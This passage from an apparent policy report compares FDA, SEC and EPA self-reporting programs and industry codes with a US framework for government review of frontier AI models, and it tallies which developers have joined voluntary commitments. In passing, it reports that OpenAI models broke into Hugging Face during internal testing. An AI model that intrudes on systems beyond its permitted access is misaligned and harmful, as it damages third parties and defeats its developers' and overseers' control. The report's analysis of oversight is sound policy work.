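The FDA's experience suggests that participation in the AI framework will depend heavily on whether customers care about it. Food manufacturers can ask a supplier for its "no questions" letter, and grain buyers can check whether a crop has completed its consultation. AI customers, however, cannot look up which models the government has reviewed. Unless developers can prove to buyers that they took part, the framework may resemble the old cosmetics register, and officials' power to intervene may be developers' main reason to join.

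The AI framework also differs in keeping reviews confidential. Food companies often chose not to notify the FDA because it would publish their notices, so confidentiality may remove one of the main objections to taking part. But the FDA's letters and its list of withdrawn notices at least let outsiders see which companies had come forward and then backed out. If an AI developer began a review and left when officials raised concerns, the public would probably never know.

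The companies able to train the most advanced AI models, like crop developers, are far fewer and better known than firms in the food industry, so officials can at least notice which of them have not come forward. With food, the FDA had to estimate how many firms were clearing ingredients on their own. It arrived at about 1,028 by assuming that those firms resembled the ones in its files.

An undisclosed AI model is harder to notice than an undisclosed ingredient. NRDC and EWG found undisclosed ingredients through labels, company websites and trade shows, and laboratories can test a food or cosmetic bought in a shop. Officials can test an AI model in much the same way once its developer releases it, but before then only the developer may know it exists. An ingredient that never leaves the factory cannot make the public ill, whereas a model can cause harm during internal testing, as OpenAI's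 did at Hugging Face.

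## What happened when the SEC and EPA asked firms to report themselves?

The FDA asked companies about lawful products. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) have asked companies to admit that they broke the law, which sounds like a harder request. Yet in one SEC program, firms that handled nearly all of a market reported themselves.

### When it pays to confess

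A self-reporting program treats firms more leniently if they report their own conduct to a regulator. In *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, Kaplow and Shavell (1994) set out the basic theory, in which a firm reports if the penalty for reporting is no more than the expected penalty for staying silent, which is the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught. With a $10 million fine and a 20 percent chance of detection, the expected penalty for silence is $2 million, so the firm reports if the penalty for reporting is $2 million or less.

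The regulator saves money because it doesn't have to find the firms that report. Firms that dislike risk also benefit, because they face a known cost instead of an uncertain one. Deterrence need not weaken, since a firm considering breaking the rule expects to pay about $2 million either way.

This scheme depends on detection. If the regulator never caught anyone, even a $10 billion fine would produce no reports. Firms differ in how easily a regulator can catch them. Suppose 100 firms have committed the same violation, and their chances of getting caught are spread evenly from 0 to 40 percent. If reporting costs $2 million and getting caught costs $10 million, the 50 firms with a chance above 20 percent report. Cutting the cost of reporting to $1 million brings in 25 more, but it also makes the violation cheaper for everyone. The regulator could instead keep the cost at $2 million and get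 the same 75 reports by doubling each firm's chance of getting caught.

The firms that stay silent are the ones best able to hide, not necessarily the worst offenders. If reporting costs every firm the same, those facing the largest fines gain the most from it. A firm with a 10 percent chance of getting caught would not spend $2 million on reporting to avoid a $10 million fine, but it would to avoid a $50 million fine. A self-reporting program can therefore attract serious offenders if they think the regulator might catch them.

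### Municipal bonds

American cities, school districts and hospitals borrow money by issuing municipal bonds, which firms called underwriters sell to investors. The issuers promise to publish regular financial updates. When they issue new bonds, they must disclose any serious failure to keep that promise in the previous five years. Many issuers falsely claimed to have had no such failures, and underwriters repeated the claim without checking it properly.

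In March 2014 the SEC offered underwriters and issuers standard terms under its Municipalities Continuing Disclosure Cooperation initiative. An underwriter that reported itself would pay a set amount for each faulty offering, up to $500,000 in total. Issuers would pay no fine. Instead, they would have to bring late filings up to date within 180 days, mention the settlement in their bond documents for five years, and certify after one year that they had complied, according to Bond Case Briefs' *The SEC MCDC Initiative and Issuer Settlements* (2016).

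The first 36 underwriters settled in June 2015. They had handled more than 70 percent of municipal bond offerings over the previous four years, according to Financial Advisor's *SEC Fines 36 Firms Over Muni Bond Disclosures*. Another 22 settled that autumn, and the last 14 settled in February 2016, bringing the total to 72 (SEC, 2016). Addleman (2016), in *SEC MCDC Enforcement Initiative Update*, puts their combined market share at about 96 percent. The 72 firms paid just over $18 million in fines, or about $250,000 each. The settlements did not return money to investors.

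The terms suited large underwriters, because once a firm had found enough faulty offerings to reach the $500,000 limit, it could report any others without paying more. The Bond Buyer's *Lessons from the SEC's First Wave of MCDC Settlements* describes the first group to settle as a cross-section of the industry, "although weighted toward the largest firms". Small firms could also stay out without much changing the 96 percent market share, so that figure isn't the percentage of underwriters that took part.

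The SEC could also check these claims easily. Issuers post their financial updates on a public website, so an investigator could compare an issuer's claim of a clean record with the dates of its filings. An underwriter deciding whether to stay silent knew that the evidence against it was already online.

In August 2016 the SEC settled with 71 municipal issuers from 45 states. Its enforcement chief said the cases revealed "a widespread and pervasive problem", according to The Bond Buyer's *SEC Issuer Settlements Show Widespread, Pervasive Disclosure Problems*. The 71 were a tiny fraction of the tens of thousands of municipal issuers in the United States. But the SEC did not have to charge every issuer that reported itself, so many more may have come forward.

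### How underwriters could expose issuers

An underwriter that reported a faulty offering also gave the SEC evidence about the issuer whose bonds it had sold. The published settlements described false statements by unnamed issuers, but the SEC could easily identify them. Underwriters had to report by September 10, 2014, and issuers by December 1, according to Bond Case Briefs' *36 Underwriters to Pay $9.3M to Settle Under SEC MCDC Program* (2015). For the almost 12 weeks between those deadlines, an issuer had to decide whether to report without knowing whether its underwriter had already reported the same bonds.

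Suppose an issuer thinks the SEC has a 5 percent chance of discovering its false statement on its own and that its underwriter has a 60 percent chance of reporting it. The issuer escapes only if neither happens, which has a probability of 0.95 × 0.40, or 38 percent. The possibility of a report raises its chance of getting caught from 5 to 62 percent, even if the SEC hires no more investigators. Underwriters that had sold an offering together could expose each other in the same way.

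AI developers also have partners who may report awkward facts about their models, as Amazon did with Fable 5. But Amazon's researchers could study that model because Anthropic had released it. A developer that keeps an unreleased model to itself doesn't face this risk.

The SEC gave the lenient terms only to underwriters that had reported themselves (Bond Case Briefs, *Another Round of Favorable SEC Settlements, But Only for Underwriters that Self-Reported*, 2015). Because so little of the market was left outside the settlements, it is hard to tell how many of the underwriters that did not come forward had anything to report.

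### Mutual fund fees

The SEC tried a similar approach in February 2018 with its Share Class Selection Disclosure Initiative. Mutual funds often sell the same investments in several share classes, which charge different fees. Some classes carry a "12b-1 fee", an annual charge that pays the firm that sold the fund. On a $100,000 investment, a 0.25 percent fee costs the client $250 a year. The SEC had already brought numerous cases against advisers that collected this fee when the client could have bought a cheaper class of the same fund, and that had not properly disclosed the conflict of interest, according to Dinsmore's *SEC Announces Share Class Selection Disclosure Initiative* (2018).

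Advisers that reported themselves had to repay their clients and correct their disclosures, but the SEC's enforcement staff would not recommend a fine, so these firms would lose little beyond what they owed their clients. According to Jones Day's *SEC Focus on Retail Investors* (2019), the SEC also warned that firms that stayed silent would probably face heavier sanctions than in earlier cases.

In March 2019 the SEC (2019) announced settlements with 79 advisers, which agreed to return more than $125 million (about $1.6 million per adviser), mostly to ordinary investors. Another 16 settled in September 2019 and two more in April 2020, for a total of 97. The April cases also included a firm that had reported itself within months of the deadline. By then the SEC had ordered advisers to return more than $139 million (SEC, 2020).

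On the day it announced the 16 settlements, the SEC also charged an adviser that could have reported itself but had not (Dechert, *SEC Announces Results of Share Class Selection Disclosure Initiative*, 2019). That case made the warning more believable, but one case isn't enough to estimate how likely the SEC was to catch an adviser that didn't report itself. The participation rate is also unknown. About 13,000 advisers were registered with the SEC at the time, but many had never received these fees and had nothing to report.

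Some firms may have reported conduct they did not consider illegal. The advisers settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings, and Dechert describes industry letters objecting to the standard the SEC was applying. One objection was that advisers would have to check their clients' eligibility every time a fund added a share class. Another was that it was unclear who was responsible when an outside manager had chosen the class. A cautious firm might have repaid its clients to avoid a dispute with the SEC, while a bolder firm with the same record might have stayed silent.

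### Companies that left instead of disclosing

A firm can sometimes avoid disclosure by giving up the benefit that requires it. The OTC Bulletin Board was an electronic service that displayed prices for American shares not listed on a stock exchange. Before 1999, companies could appear on it without filing financial reports with the SEC, but a rule introduced that year required them to file if they wanted to stay.

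More than 2,600 companies left the OTC Bulletin Board, about three quarters of those that had not been filing with the SEC. Bushee and Leuz (2005) found in *Economic Consequences of SEC Disclosure Regulation* that the requirements forced smaller firms off the board. Preparing audited accounts costs a small company almost as much as a somewhat larger one, so many honest companies may have left because of the expense. Others may have had something to hide, and an observer can't tell the two groups apart from their departure alone.

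These companies could leave because their shares could still trade through the Pink Sheets, another price service, which did not require SEC registration. Larger companies had less choice. At the time, any publicly traded company with more than $10 million in assets and more than 500 registered shareholders had to file wherever its shares traded, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog (2017). The SEC has since limited this option by amending another rule, which now ties public price quotations in these markets to regular disclosure. *When Disclosure Pays* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance) describes this as the first direct link between the two.

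Bushee and Leuz also found that shares in companies that had been filing all along rose in price and became easier to trade, perhaps because investors worried less about the other companies on the board. The rule improved the board partly by removing companies from it, and investors in those companies knew no more about them than before.

If federal agencies bought only reviewed AI models, the government would likewise learn more about the developers that wanted the contracts but nothing new about those that didn't need them.

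### Responsible Care

The chemical industry's Responsible Care program is more direct evidence of which firms join a voluntary program. The Chemical Manufacturers Association created it in 1989, five years after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Polls showed that most Americans did not distinguish between chemical companies, so an accident at one hurt the reputation of all. Every member of the association had to adopt the program's codes, which contained more than 100 management practices but no emissions targets. Companies assessed their own progress. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

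King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, studied about 1,500 chemical companies from 1987 to 1996, using the emissions that factories have to report to the EPA. They weighted chemicals by toxicity and compared each factory's emissions with the amount expected for its size and type of production. In 1990, 130 of these companies were in the program, and by 1996, 160 were.

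Participants tended to be larger, better known and more focused on chemicals. They also polluted more than similar companies and more often worked in the dirtier parts of the industry. King and Lenox had predicted both patterns, reasoning that well-known companies suffer most when the public turns against their industry and that heavy polluters gain most from being able to say, after an accident or in court, that they followed the accepted code.

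They describe the second pattern as adverse selection, because a badge meant to identify responsible companies attracted polluters. The same pattern would have helped a program meant to inspect the riskiest firms. But Responsible Care attracted polluters partly because it required so little of them. If the association had sent inspectors and published their findings, many of the dirtier companies might have stayed away.

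Membership did not seem to make companies cleaner. The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, but King and Lenox found that members improved more slowly than other companies, relative to their sectors. The difference was no longer statistically significant when they controlled for fixed differences between companies, though few companies joined or left after 1990, so that test had few changes in membership to measure. The results give good reason to doubt that the program sped up improvement, and weaker reason to think it slowed it.

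The study has other limits. Members may have reported their emissions more fully than other companies, which would make them look dirtier. They may also have produced more per worker. King and Lenox measured a factory's size by its number of employees, so a productive factory would seem to pollute too much for its size. The codes also covered more than toxic emissions.

The companies counted as participants in 1990 belonged to a trade association dating from 1872, and many had presumably joined for its lobbying. They had to accept Responsible Care to stay. The study's findings on selection may therefore reflect which companies join trade associations more than which ones volunteer for environmental codes. King and Lenox looked separately at companies that joined or left after 1990 and found little evidence that they differed from existing members.

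### Programs that could expel their members

If weak checks attract poor performers, stronger ones should keep them out. Michael Lenox and Jennifer Nash tested this in a 2003 paper, "Industry self-regulation and adverse selection", by comparing four trade association programs. They found that polluters were overrepresented in one of them, Responsible Care, but that programs with a credible threat of expulsion could avoid this. Nash's *Industry Codes of Practice* describes how the four programs worked around 2000.

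| Program | Who had to adopt it? | Outside verification | Main sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care (chemical makers) | All association members | Optional | Pressure from other members |
| Responsible Distribution Process (chemical distributors) | All association members | Compulsory | Expulsion |
| Sustainable Forestry Initiative (forestry and paper) | All association members | Optional | Expulsion |
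| Encouraging Environmental Excellence (textiles) | Nobody; about a third of members joined | None | No formal sanction |

The chemical distributors' association carried out its threat to expel members. In 1995 it expelled three companies for refusing to send their policies to an outside reviewer, and it later expelled nine more for refusing inspections. Distributors accepted these rules partly because they were tired of separate audits by each of the chemical makers that supplied them. A distributor that left the program could lose suppliers.

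Four programs are too few to isolate the effect of expulsion. The industries differed in how much they polluted, who their customers were and why they had adopted a code. The textile program, for instance, mostly attracted companies that supplied brands such as Levi's and The Gap, which had their own codes of conduct. Expulsion also improves a program's membership without improving the expelled companies. That is fine for an association protecting its reputation, but a government that expelled the developer of a dangerous AI model would no longer be able to monitor the model.

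Responsible Care later tightened its rules. Andrew King, one of the two researchers who studied it, wrote in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that their research helped bring this about.

### EPA self-audits

Since 1995 the EPA's Audit Policy has reduced or waived fines for companies that discover violations through their own audits, report them and correct them within 60 days (Stafford 2005, *Does Self-Policing Help the Environment?*). The EPA can still recover any money the company saved by breaking the rules.

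In *Coerced Confessions*, Short and Toffel (2008) used data on facilities that reported violations under the policy to study what led them to do so. Facilities were more likely to report themselves if regulators had recently inspected them or taken other enforcement action against them. This fits the theory, since a recent inspection makes another easier to imagine. But inspectors don't choose facilities at random. They may visit those they suspect of violations, and these would also have more to report, which could explain some of the link.

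*Corporate Self-Policing and the Environment*, by contrast, found no evidence that inspections and enforcement led more companies to report themselves. It compared all 551 companies that used the policy between October 1998 and September 2000 with a random sample of 551 others that regulators had caught breaking environmental law in the same period. The comparison group may help explain the disagreement. Because regulators had caught these companies, many had probably been inspected too, which would hide part of any effect.

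The same study found that large companies used the policy more than small ones, and that they mostly reported paperwork failures rather than illegal emissions or permit violations. A regulator could receive hundreds of reports and learn little about the most harmful conduct. Because audits create records that an employee could leak or a court could demand, a company that suspects a serious problem may prefer not to audit, like the AI developer that avoids testing its own model.

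*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) found that companies that reported violations and promised to police themselves went on to improve their compliance and environmental performance, and that regulators scrutinized them less. Fewer inspections alone could make a company's record look cleaner, because inspectors would find fewer violations. The evidence on pollution is therefore more convincing. A 2008 version of the study found that self-policing facilities had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution.

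In that earlier version, the improvement appeared among facilities with clean records, but there was no evidence of it among those with a history of problems. Self-reporting was therefore a reliable sign of good intentions only from facilities that regulators already had reason to trust. Even at those facilities, managers who had already decided to clean up may have reported old violations as a first step. If so, the program identified facilities that were going to improve anyway and did not cause the improvement.

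Later work by Short and Toffel, described in Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Virtue or Else*, suggests that companies are more likely to keep such promises when regulators watch them closely than when regulators threaten them. If so, the EPA takes a risk by rewarding self-reporters with fewer inspections.

### Reporting a violation and reporting a capability

These results apply only partly to AI, because the SEC and EPA programs deal with violations, whereas having a highly capable model is legal. A firm that has broken the law already faces a possible fine, which the regulator can offer to reduce. An AI developer that keeps quiet about its model faces no fine under the executive order, so officials have no such offer to make. The closest thing to a penalty is the risk that officials will use other powers, as they did against Anthropic in June 2026.

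This risk differs from a fine, though the order's defenders could liken the two, because a fine punishes past conduct and a restriction on a model is meant to prevent future harm. Suppose restrictions would cost a developer $10 million, and officials have a 20 percent chance of discovering the model's abilities if the developer says nothing. Silence then costs $2 million on average, while reporting costs the full $10 million if officials restrict the model as they otherwise would. To make reporting worthwhile, officials would have to waive restrictions that account for at least 80 percent of that cost.

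The SEC could be that generous because a fine would have done little more for clients once an adviser had repaid them and corrected its disclosures. But if officials waived most of the restrictions on a dangerous model, they would lose the protection they sought by identifying it. They could more easily be lenient with a developer that had already fixed the problem, for instance by adding safeguards before it came forward. The EPA's 60-day deadline for corrections similarly ties leniency to fixing the problem.

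Congress could penalize silence by requiring developers to report capable models, as the FDA has proposed for food ingredients. A developer that failed to report would then be breaking the law even if the model itself was legal, and officials could forgive late reports without giving up their power to restrict the model. Failures to report would still be hard to detect, because developers keep their internal test results on their own computers, whereas the SEC could check municipal issuers' claims against a public website.

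## Which AI developers have joined and kept earlier commitments?

Since 2023, governments have asked AI developers to make voluntary promises. Most signers joined publicly, so outsiders can see who they are, but finding out whether they kept their promises is much harder.

### Who signed what

In July 2023, seven companies promised the Biden White House that they would test their models for dangerous abilities, protect the models' parameters from theft and report publicly on what the models could do. Nine more companies joined later. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks, documents that set out which risks a company would consider intolerable and what it would do about them. Four more had joined by early 2025. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI followed in July 2025. Signing is voluntary but gives companies a recognized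 way to meet binding duties under EU law.

The other two commitments, CAISI's testing agreements and the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, are American. The Joint Commitment, which some reports call the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, dates from a lunch with President Trump on September 29, 2026.

In the table, "No" means a developer had a known chance to join and did not. A dash means there is no public sign that it was invited.

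| Developer | White House 2023 | Seoul 2024 | EU code (August 2025) | CAISI agreement (by May 2026) | Joint Commitment 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July 2023 | Yes | Yes | 2024 | Yes |
| Anthropic | July 2023 | Yes | Yes | 2024 | Yes |
| Google | July 2023 | Yes | Yes | 2026 | Yes |
| Microsoft | July 2023 | Yes | Yes | 2026 | No |
| Amazon | July 2023 | Yes | Yes | — | No |
| Meta | July 2023 | Yes | No | — | Yes |
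| xAI (now part of SpaceX) | — | Yes | One chapter of three | 2026 | Yes |
| Nvidia | September 2023 | Joined later | No | — | Yes |
| IBM, Cohere | September 2023 | Yes | Yes | — | — |
| Inflection | July 2023 | Yes | No | — | — |
| Apple | July 2024 | — | No | — | — |
| Adobe, Salesforce, Stability AI | September 2023 | — | No | — | — |
| Palantir, Scale AI | September 2023 | — | — | — | — |
| Mistral (France) | — | Yes | Yes | — | — |
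| Zhipu (China) | — | Yes | No | — | — |
| MiniMax, 01.AI (China) | — | Joined later | No | — | — |
| DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot (China) | — | — | No | — | — |

Some of the dashes may hide refusals, because governments seldom publish their invitation lists. More than 30 people sat at the table in September 2026, but only six company leaders signed, according to AFP's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026). Others have simple explanations. For example, xAI had announced its existence only days before the first White House signing.

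Three Chinese developers joined the Seoul commitments, so at least some Chinese companies are willing to make safety promises to foreign governments. The EU code was open to any company offering the models it covers in Europe, but no Chinese developer was on the first list of signers. The American programs don't provide comparable evidence, because there is no sign that officials ever asked a Chinese company to join.

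Smaller companies are well represented among signers when organizers sought them out. The Seoul signers included the American startup Magic and companies from South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. About half the early signers of the EU code were little-known European firms. By contrast, CAISI had announced agreements only with five prominent American developers by May 2026.

### Developers pick commitments by their terms

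Meta refused to sign the EU code in July 2025, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went further than the law it was meant to explain. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security and objected to the rest, particularly the chapter on copyright. A regulator who knew only that xAI had not signed the full code might suspect it of hiding a dangerous model, even though xAI had accepted the chapter on dangerous models.

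Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, drafted the Joint Commitment fourteen months after Meta turned down the EU code. He got the idea while talking to House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner, then sent a draft to other executives before the September lunch, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). The text, which has fewer than 400 words, calls for companies to put "robust internal controls" on their models, give internal teams the power to oversee them, hire an outside auditor and have a board committee review the results. It sets no penalties, although Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) notes that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to. Elon Musk, who signed for xAI, said the executives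 had essentially agreed to "grading each other's homework", according to AFP.

The Joint Commitment also contains no promise to let the government test a model. A company could carry out all four steps without asking the NSA for a determination, so signing is weak evidence of whether it would opt in.

Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos were both at the lunch. Microsoft does not seem to object to voluntary pledges in general, since six weeks later it signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, in which companies promised shutdown mechanisms and outside testing. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists ten company signers, including Mistral, Cohere, Hugging Face and Sakana AI, but not Google or Meta, which had both signed Trump's document. Google and Microsoft then both signed the Dumfries House Principles, a set of ten British principles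 published in December, according to *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* (LaCasse).

Only OpenAI and Anthropic have joined all seven of these commitments. Each of the other large developers has stayed out of at least one, with no obvious link between how risky a developer is and which commitments it has joined.

Nobody can yet judge whether the six signers of the Joint Commitment have kept it. The September text gave no dates, but in early December the companies agreed on some dates with the White House's AI task force. By December 31, each company is to form a safety team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027, and each company aims to hold its first board review by the same date. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model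 safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

### How well companies kept their promises to the White House

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies that signed the 2023 commitments on what they had made public by the end of 2024. It broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had an outside team attack its models or ran a program to detect insider threats. Two of the researchers independently scored every company on every indicator, for 480 decisions each. They agreed on 75.6 percent and settled the rest in discussion with their coauthors.

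The average company met 53 percent of the indicators. OpenAI did best with 83.3 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80.0, Google with 76.7 and Microsoft with 73.3. Amazon and Meta both scored 66.7. Apple came last with 13.3 percent, but it had signed a year after the first group and so had only five months to show results.

Companies that signed in July 2023 scored an average of 69.0 percent, and those that signed that September averaged 44.6 percent. The September group had been committed for 15 months by the time of scoring, so signing two months later is unlikely to explain the gap. Wang and colleagues suggest that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better, which would mean that the companies that volunteered first had the least to change.

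Inflection was the exception in the July group, scoring 36.7 percent, well below the average of the companies that signed later. The other six averaged about 74 percent, and all of them belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of advanced AI. Early signing and forum membership overlap almost completely in these data, so the study cannot show which one matters. Size alone does not explain the gap, because IBM, Nvidia and Salesforce are very large and each met only about half the indicators.

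Some of the September signers also had less to do, because Palantir and Scale AI mostly don't develop large models of their own, so a promise to protect model parameters applies less to them. The July version covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, which would have let a company with weaker models sign without taking on much, while the September version covered any model more powerful than the company's own best.

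Companies kept some commitments much better than others. All 16 published information about their models' capabilities, which customers want to read about anyway. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had tested for every kind of risk named in the commitments. On protecting model parameters, 11 companies scored zero and the average score was 17 percent. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9 percent, but the individual scores it reports fit the lower number.) This pattern matches the theory of disclosure, in which companies reveal what their customers will reward.

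A score of zero doesn't prove that a company broke its promise. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons not to describe how it guards its models. The White House had not set up a way to check compliance, so Wang and colleagues could only measure what companies chose to reveal. They also gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company's other actions contradicted it. For example, Meta got the point for protecting children because of its work with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

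The indicator closest to the present program measured whether a company shared non-public information with the government. Only OpenAI and Anthropic received credit, because they had agreements giving CAISI's predecessor direct access to their models. Google and Microsoft have since signed similar agreements, which would raise the number of companies receiving credit from two to four out of 16. There would still be no public evidence that the other 12 kept this commitment, which they made to the White House.

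Signers of the Seoul commitments were supposed to publish their safety frameworks by a summit in Paris in February 2025. That spring METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found that 12 of the 20 signers had done so. The large American developers had all published frameworks, although xAI's was still a draft. None of the three Chinese signers had published one.

### When companies do not answer

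Researchers who compare AI companies often send them questions, and companies that don't answer usually score worse. For the May 2024 edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a Stanford-led team approached 19 developers, and 14 agreed to submit reports on their own practices. On average, these developers scored 58 out of 100 and disclosed new information on about 17 indicators. Without those disclosures, they would have averaged about 41 with the same practices.

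The 2025 edition included companies that had not submitted a report, and the team scored those using public information. The average score fell from 58 to about 40, partly because the team had changed many of the indicators, making the test harder, and partly because companies disclosed less. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14.

The nonprofit Future of Life Institute publishes the AI Safety Index, in which experts grade companies on their public documents and their answers to a questionnaire. In December 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. xAI, Meta, Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba received grades in the D range. When a company leaves the questionnaire blank, the graders have only its public documents, so a poor grade can reflect either dangerous practices or a failure to respond. Chinese companies may face a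 further disadvantage if the graders overlook documents published only in Chinese.

Companies can also fail to respond for reasons unrelated to safety. In 2024 *MIT Technology Review* asked the first seven White House signers what they had done to keep their promises. Wang and colleagues recount that only Inflection failed to reply. It also scored 30 points lower than any of the other six. Microsoft had hired most of Inflection's staff that March, so the company may have had few people left to keep the promises or answer the questions, rather than staying silent to hide bad news.

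### Testing agreements with CAISI

The agreements with CAISI are the earlier commitments most like seeking a designation, because a developer gives the government a model to test. OpenAI and Anthropic signed in August 2024. By the end of that year, CAISI's predecessor and its British counterpart had published results from pre-release tests of a model from each company, so there was public evidence that both had kept their agreements.

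Google, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026, 21 months after the first two. Insurance Journal reported that they did so as officials were growing alarmed about Mythos. The Trump administration had already promised in July 2025 to arrange this kind of testing with companies, so it is unclear whether the three developers had become more willing or officials had pressed them harder.

CAISI says developers frequently give it versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed. This is much more serious cooperation than signing a list of principles, because it lets officials see capabilities that the safeguards would otherwise hide. It also shows that confidential testing by a civilian agency did not deter these developers. They might feel differently about the NSA's program, in which a bad result can lead to an official label.

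Meta and Amazon were not among the five. There is no public evidence that either refused an agreement, and Amazon's researchers were willing to bring the government their concerns about Fable 5, a competitor's model.

### What is known about the August 2026 framework

Press accounts of the August 4 briefing name OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft, and mention smaller companies without naming them. Officials had already dealt with all six named companies. Four of the six had CAISI agreements, and Semafor reported before the meeting that the framework was expected to mirror the evaluations already under way. For those four, opting in may mean little more than continuing what they were doing.

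It is unclear how much the companies agreed to that day. Nolan reports that those present accepted the proposed arrangement, but Forlini describes them as companies that "may choose to participate" and reports that attendees talked about holding another event. Axios describes the meetings as staff-level, and the staff who attend a briefing usually can't promise their company's next model to the government. Most likely, the companies raised no objection to the terms but did not commit to submitting a model.

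A source told Axios that the framework depends on companies that want to be in the government's "good graces". This suggests that the program will attract developers that need something from the government, whether or not their models are dangerous.

The framework excludes open-weight models, but this may change. Officials told companies at the briefing that they were considering extending it to those models, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026). If they do, several developers in the table would get their first real chance to accept or refuse it.

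The NSA's deputy director named no companies in remarks later that month. Defense One noted that the remarks did not establish that the program was fully operating or that any developer had submitted a model through it. The public record therefore includes a list of guests, but it does not confirm that any developer has participated.

### Do developers mention government tests when they release a model?

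Release documents offer another way to find participants, since companies often use them to list the outsiders who tested a model. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. It was the obvious first candidate for the framework because it was closed, OpenAI called it the most capable model it had broadly deployed, and it was the company's first to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity on OpenAI's own scale. A model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

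OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for the launch describes "internal and external jailbreak testing" but doesn't identify the external testers or mention the US government. The dates also leave little time for a full government review. To allow the full 30 days before the public launch, OpenAI would have had to hand over the model on August 4, the day officials first went through the finished framework with companies.

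Officials may still have tested Astra. OpenAI already had an agreement with CAISI, which may have run its own tests, and a short overview could have omitted them. Axios reported that the framework was expected to include nondisclosure requirements, so OpenAI may also have had to keep a review confidential. OpenAI talked openly in June about its dealings with officials over GPT-5.6, but at that time the government's involvement was delaying a product and customers wanted to know why.

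Anthropic's documents are hard to interpret for similar reasons. When it launched Mythos 5 in June, Anthropic wrote that it would deploy the model "in collaboration with the US government". This phrase is about who would receive the model, and it leaves unclear whether officials had tested it. For the later Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic cites outside testing by METR and reports that they have the strongest overall hacking ability of any models it had released.

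A developer can show a model to CAISI without asking the NSA for a determination, so even a clear statement that the government tested a model doesn't establish that the developer asked for one. Google's July announcement about its 3.5 Flash Cyber model came before the framework existed, so Google must have given access under some other arrangement. If a company made the same announcement today, outsiders could not tell which program it meant.

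### The most capable, the most careful or the most exposed?

The CAISI agreements are some evidence that careful developers join. Wang and colleagues scored six of the large American developers. The four with the highest scores (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft) all had agreements by May 2026, while Amazon and Meta had none. OpenAI and Anthropic received credit for their agreements on one of the 30 indicators, but leaving it out would not change the top four.

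That could easily be luck, although it looks like advantageous selection by care. There are 15 ways to pick four companies out of six, so a random draw would pick the top four about 7 percent of the time. The gap is also small, since Microsoft met 22 indicators while Amazon and Meta each met 20. The two scorers at first disagreed on about a quarter of all their decisions.

xAI fits the pattern badly. It signed a CAISI agreement despite a D in the AI Safety Index and one of the lowest transparency scores. OpenAI's record is also a warning against treating its high score as proof of care. According to New York Times reporting cited by Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, OpenAI ignored staff concerns about the security of its models months before they broke into Hugging Face. A company can document its safety work thoroughly and still make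 careless decisions.

Capability explains which developers have testing agreements at least as well as carefulness does. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google make the leading American models, and all three have joined the testing program. IBM ranked first for transparency but doesn't compete to build the most powerful models, and it has no known agreement. But officials choose whom to approach, and they had little reason to approach IBM. The link between capability and participation may therefore reflect the government's priorities more than companies' willingness to join.

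Exposure to government pressure probably best explains the most recent commitments. Google, Microsoft and xAI joined CAISI's program only after Mythos had made officials nervous. Nvidia signed the Joint Commitment although it mainly makes chips, and its foreign sales depend on export licenses from the same administration. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, is a large federal contractor. But exposure does not explain why Amazon, which also sells a great deal to the government, did not sign, or why OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to testing in 2024, when developers faced little pressure to do so.

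These explanations are hard to separate because the same few companies fit all of them. The companies also watch each other, so their decisions to join are not independent. Three CAISI agreements were announced on the same day, and all six signatures on the Joint Commitment came from one lunch.

Even perfect information about these companies would settle little, because there are so few of them. Suppose there are eight leading developers, four careful and four careless, and four of the eight join a program. If all four joiners are careful, chance is an unlikely explanation, since a random draw would produce that result only once in 70 times. But if one of the four is careless, the evidence is very weak, because a random draw would include at least three careful developers 24 percent of the time. A single case like xAI's can therefore determine whether the pattern looks convincing.

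Prominent American developers have usually joined commitments when a president or summit host asked them to and the terms were mild. They have been more selective when the terms had legal or commercial consequences, as those of the EU code did. None of the earlier commitments combined an official finding about a model's danger with the risk of restrictions on its release, so a developer's willingness to sign them is weak evidence that it would bring its most dangerous model to the NSA.

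## What does self-selection do to the government's picture of the frontier?

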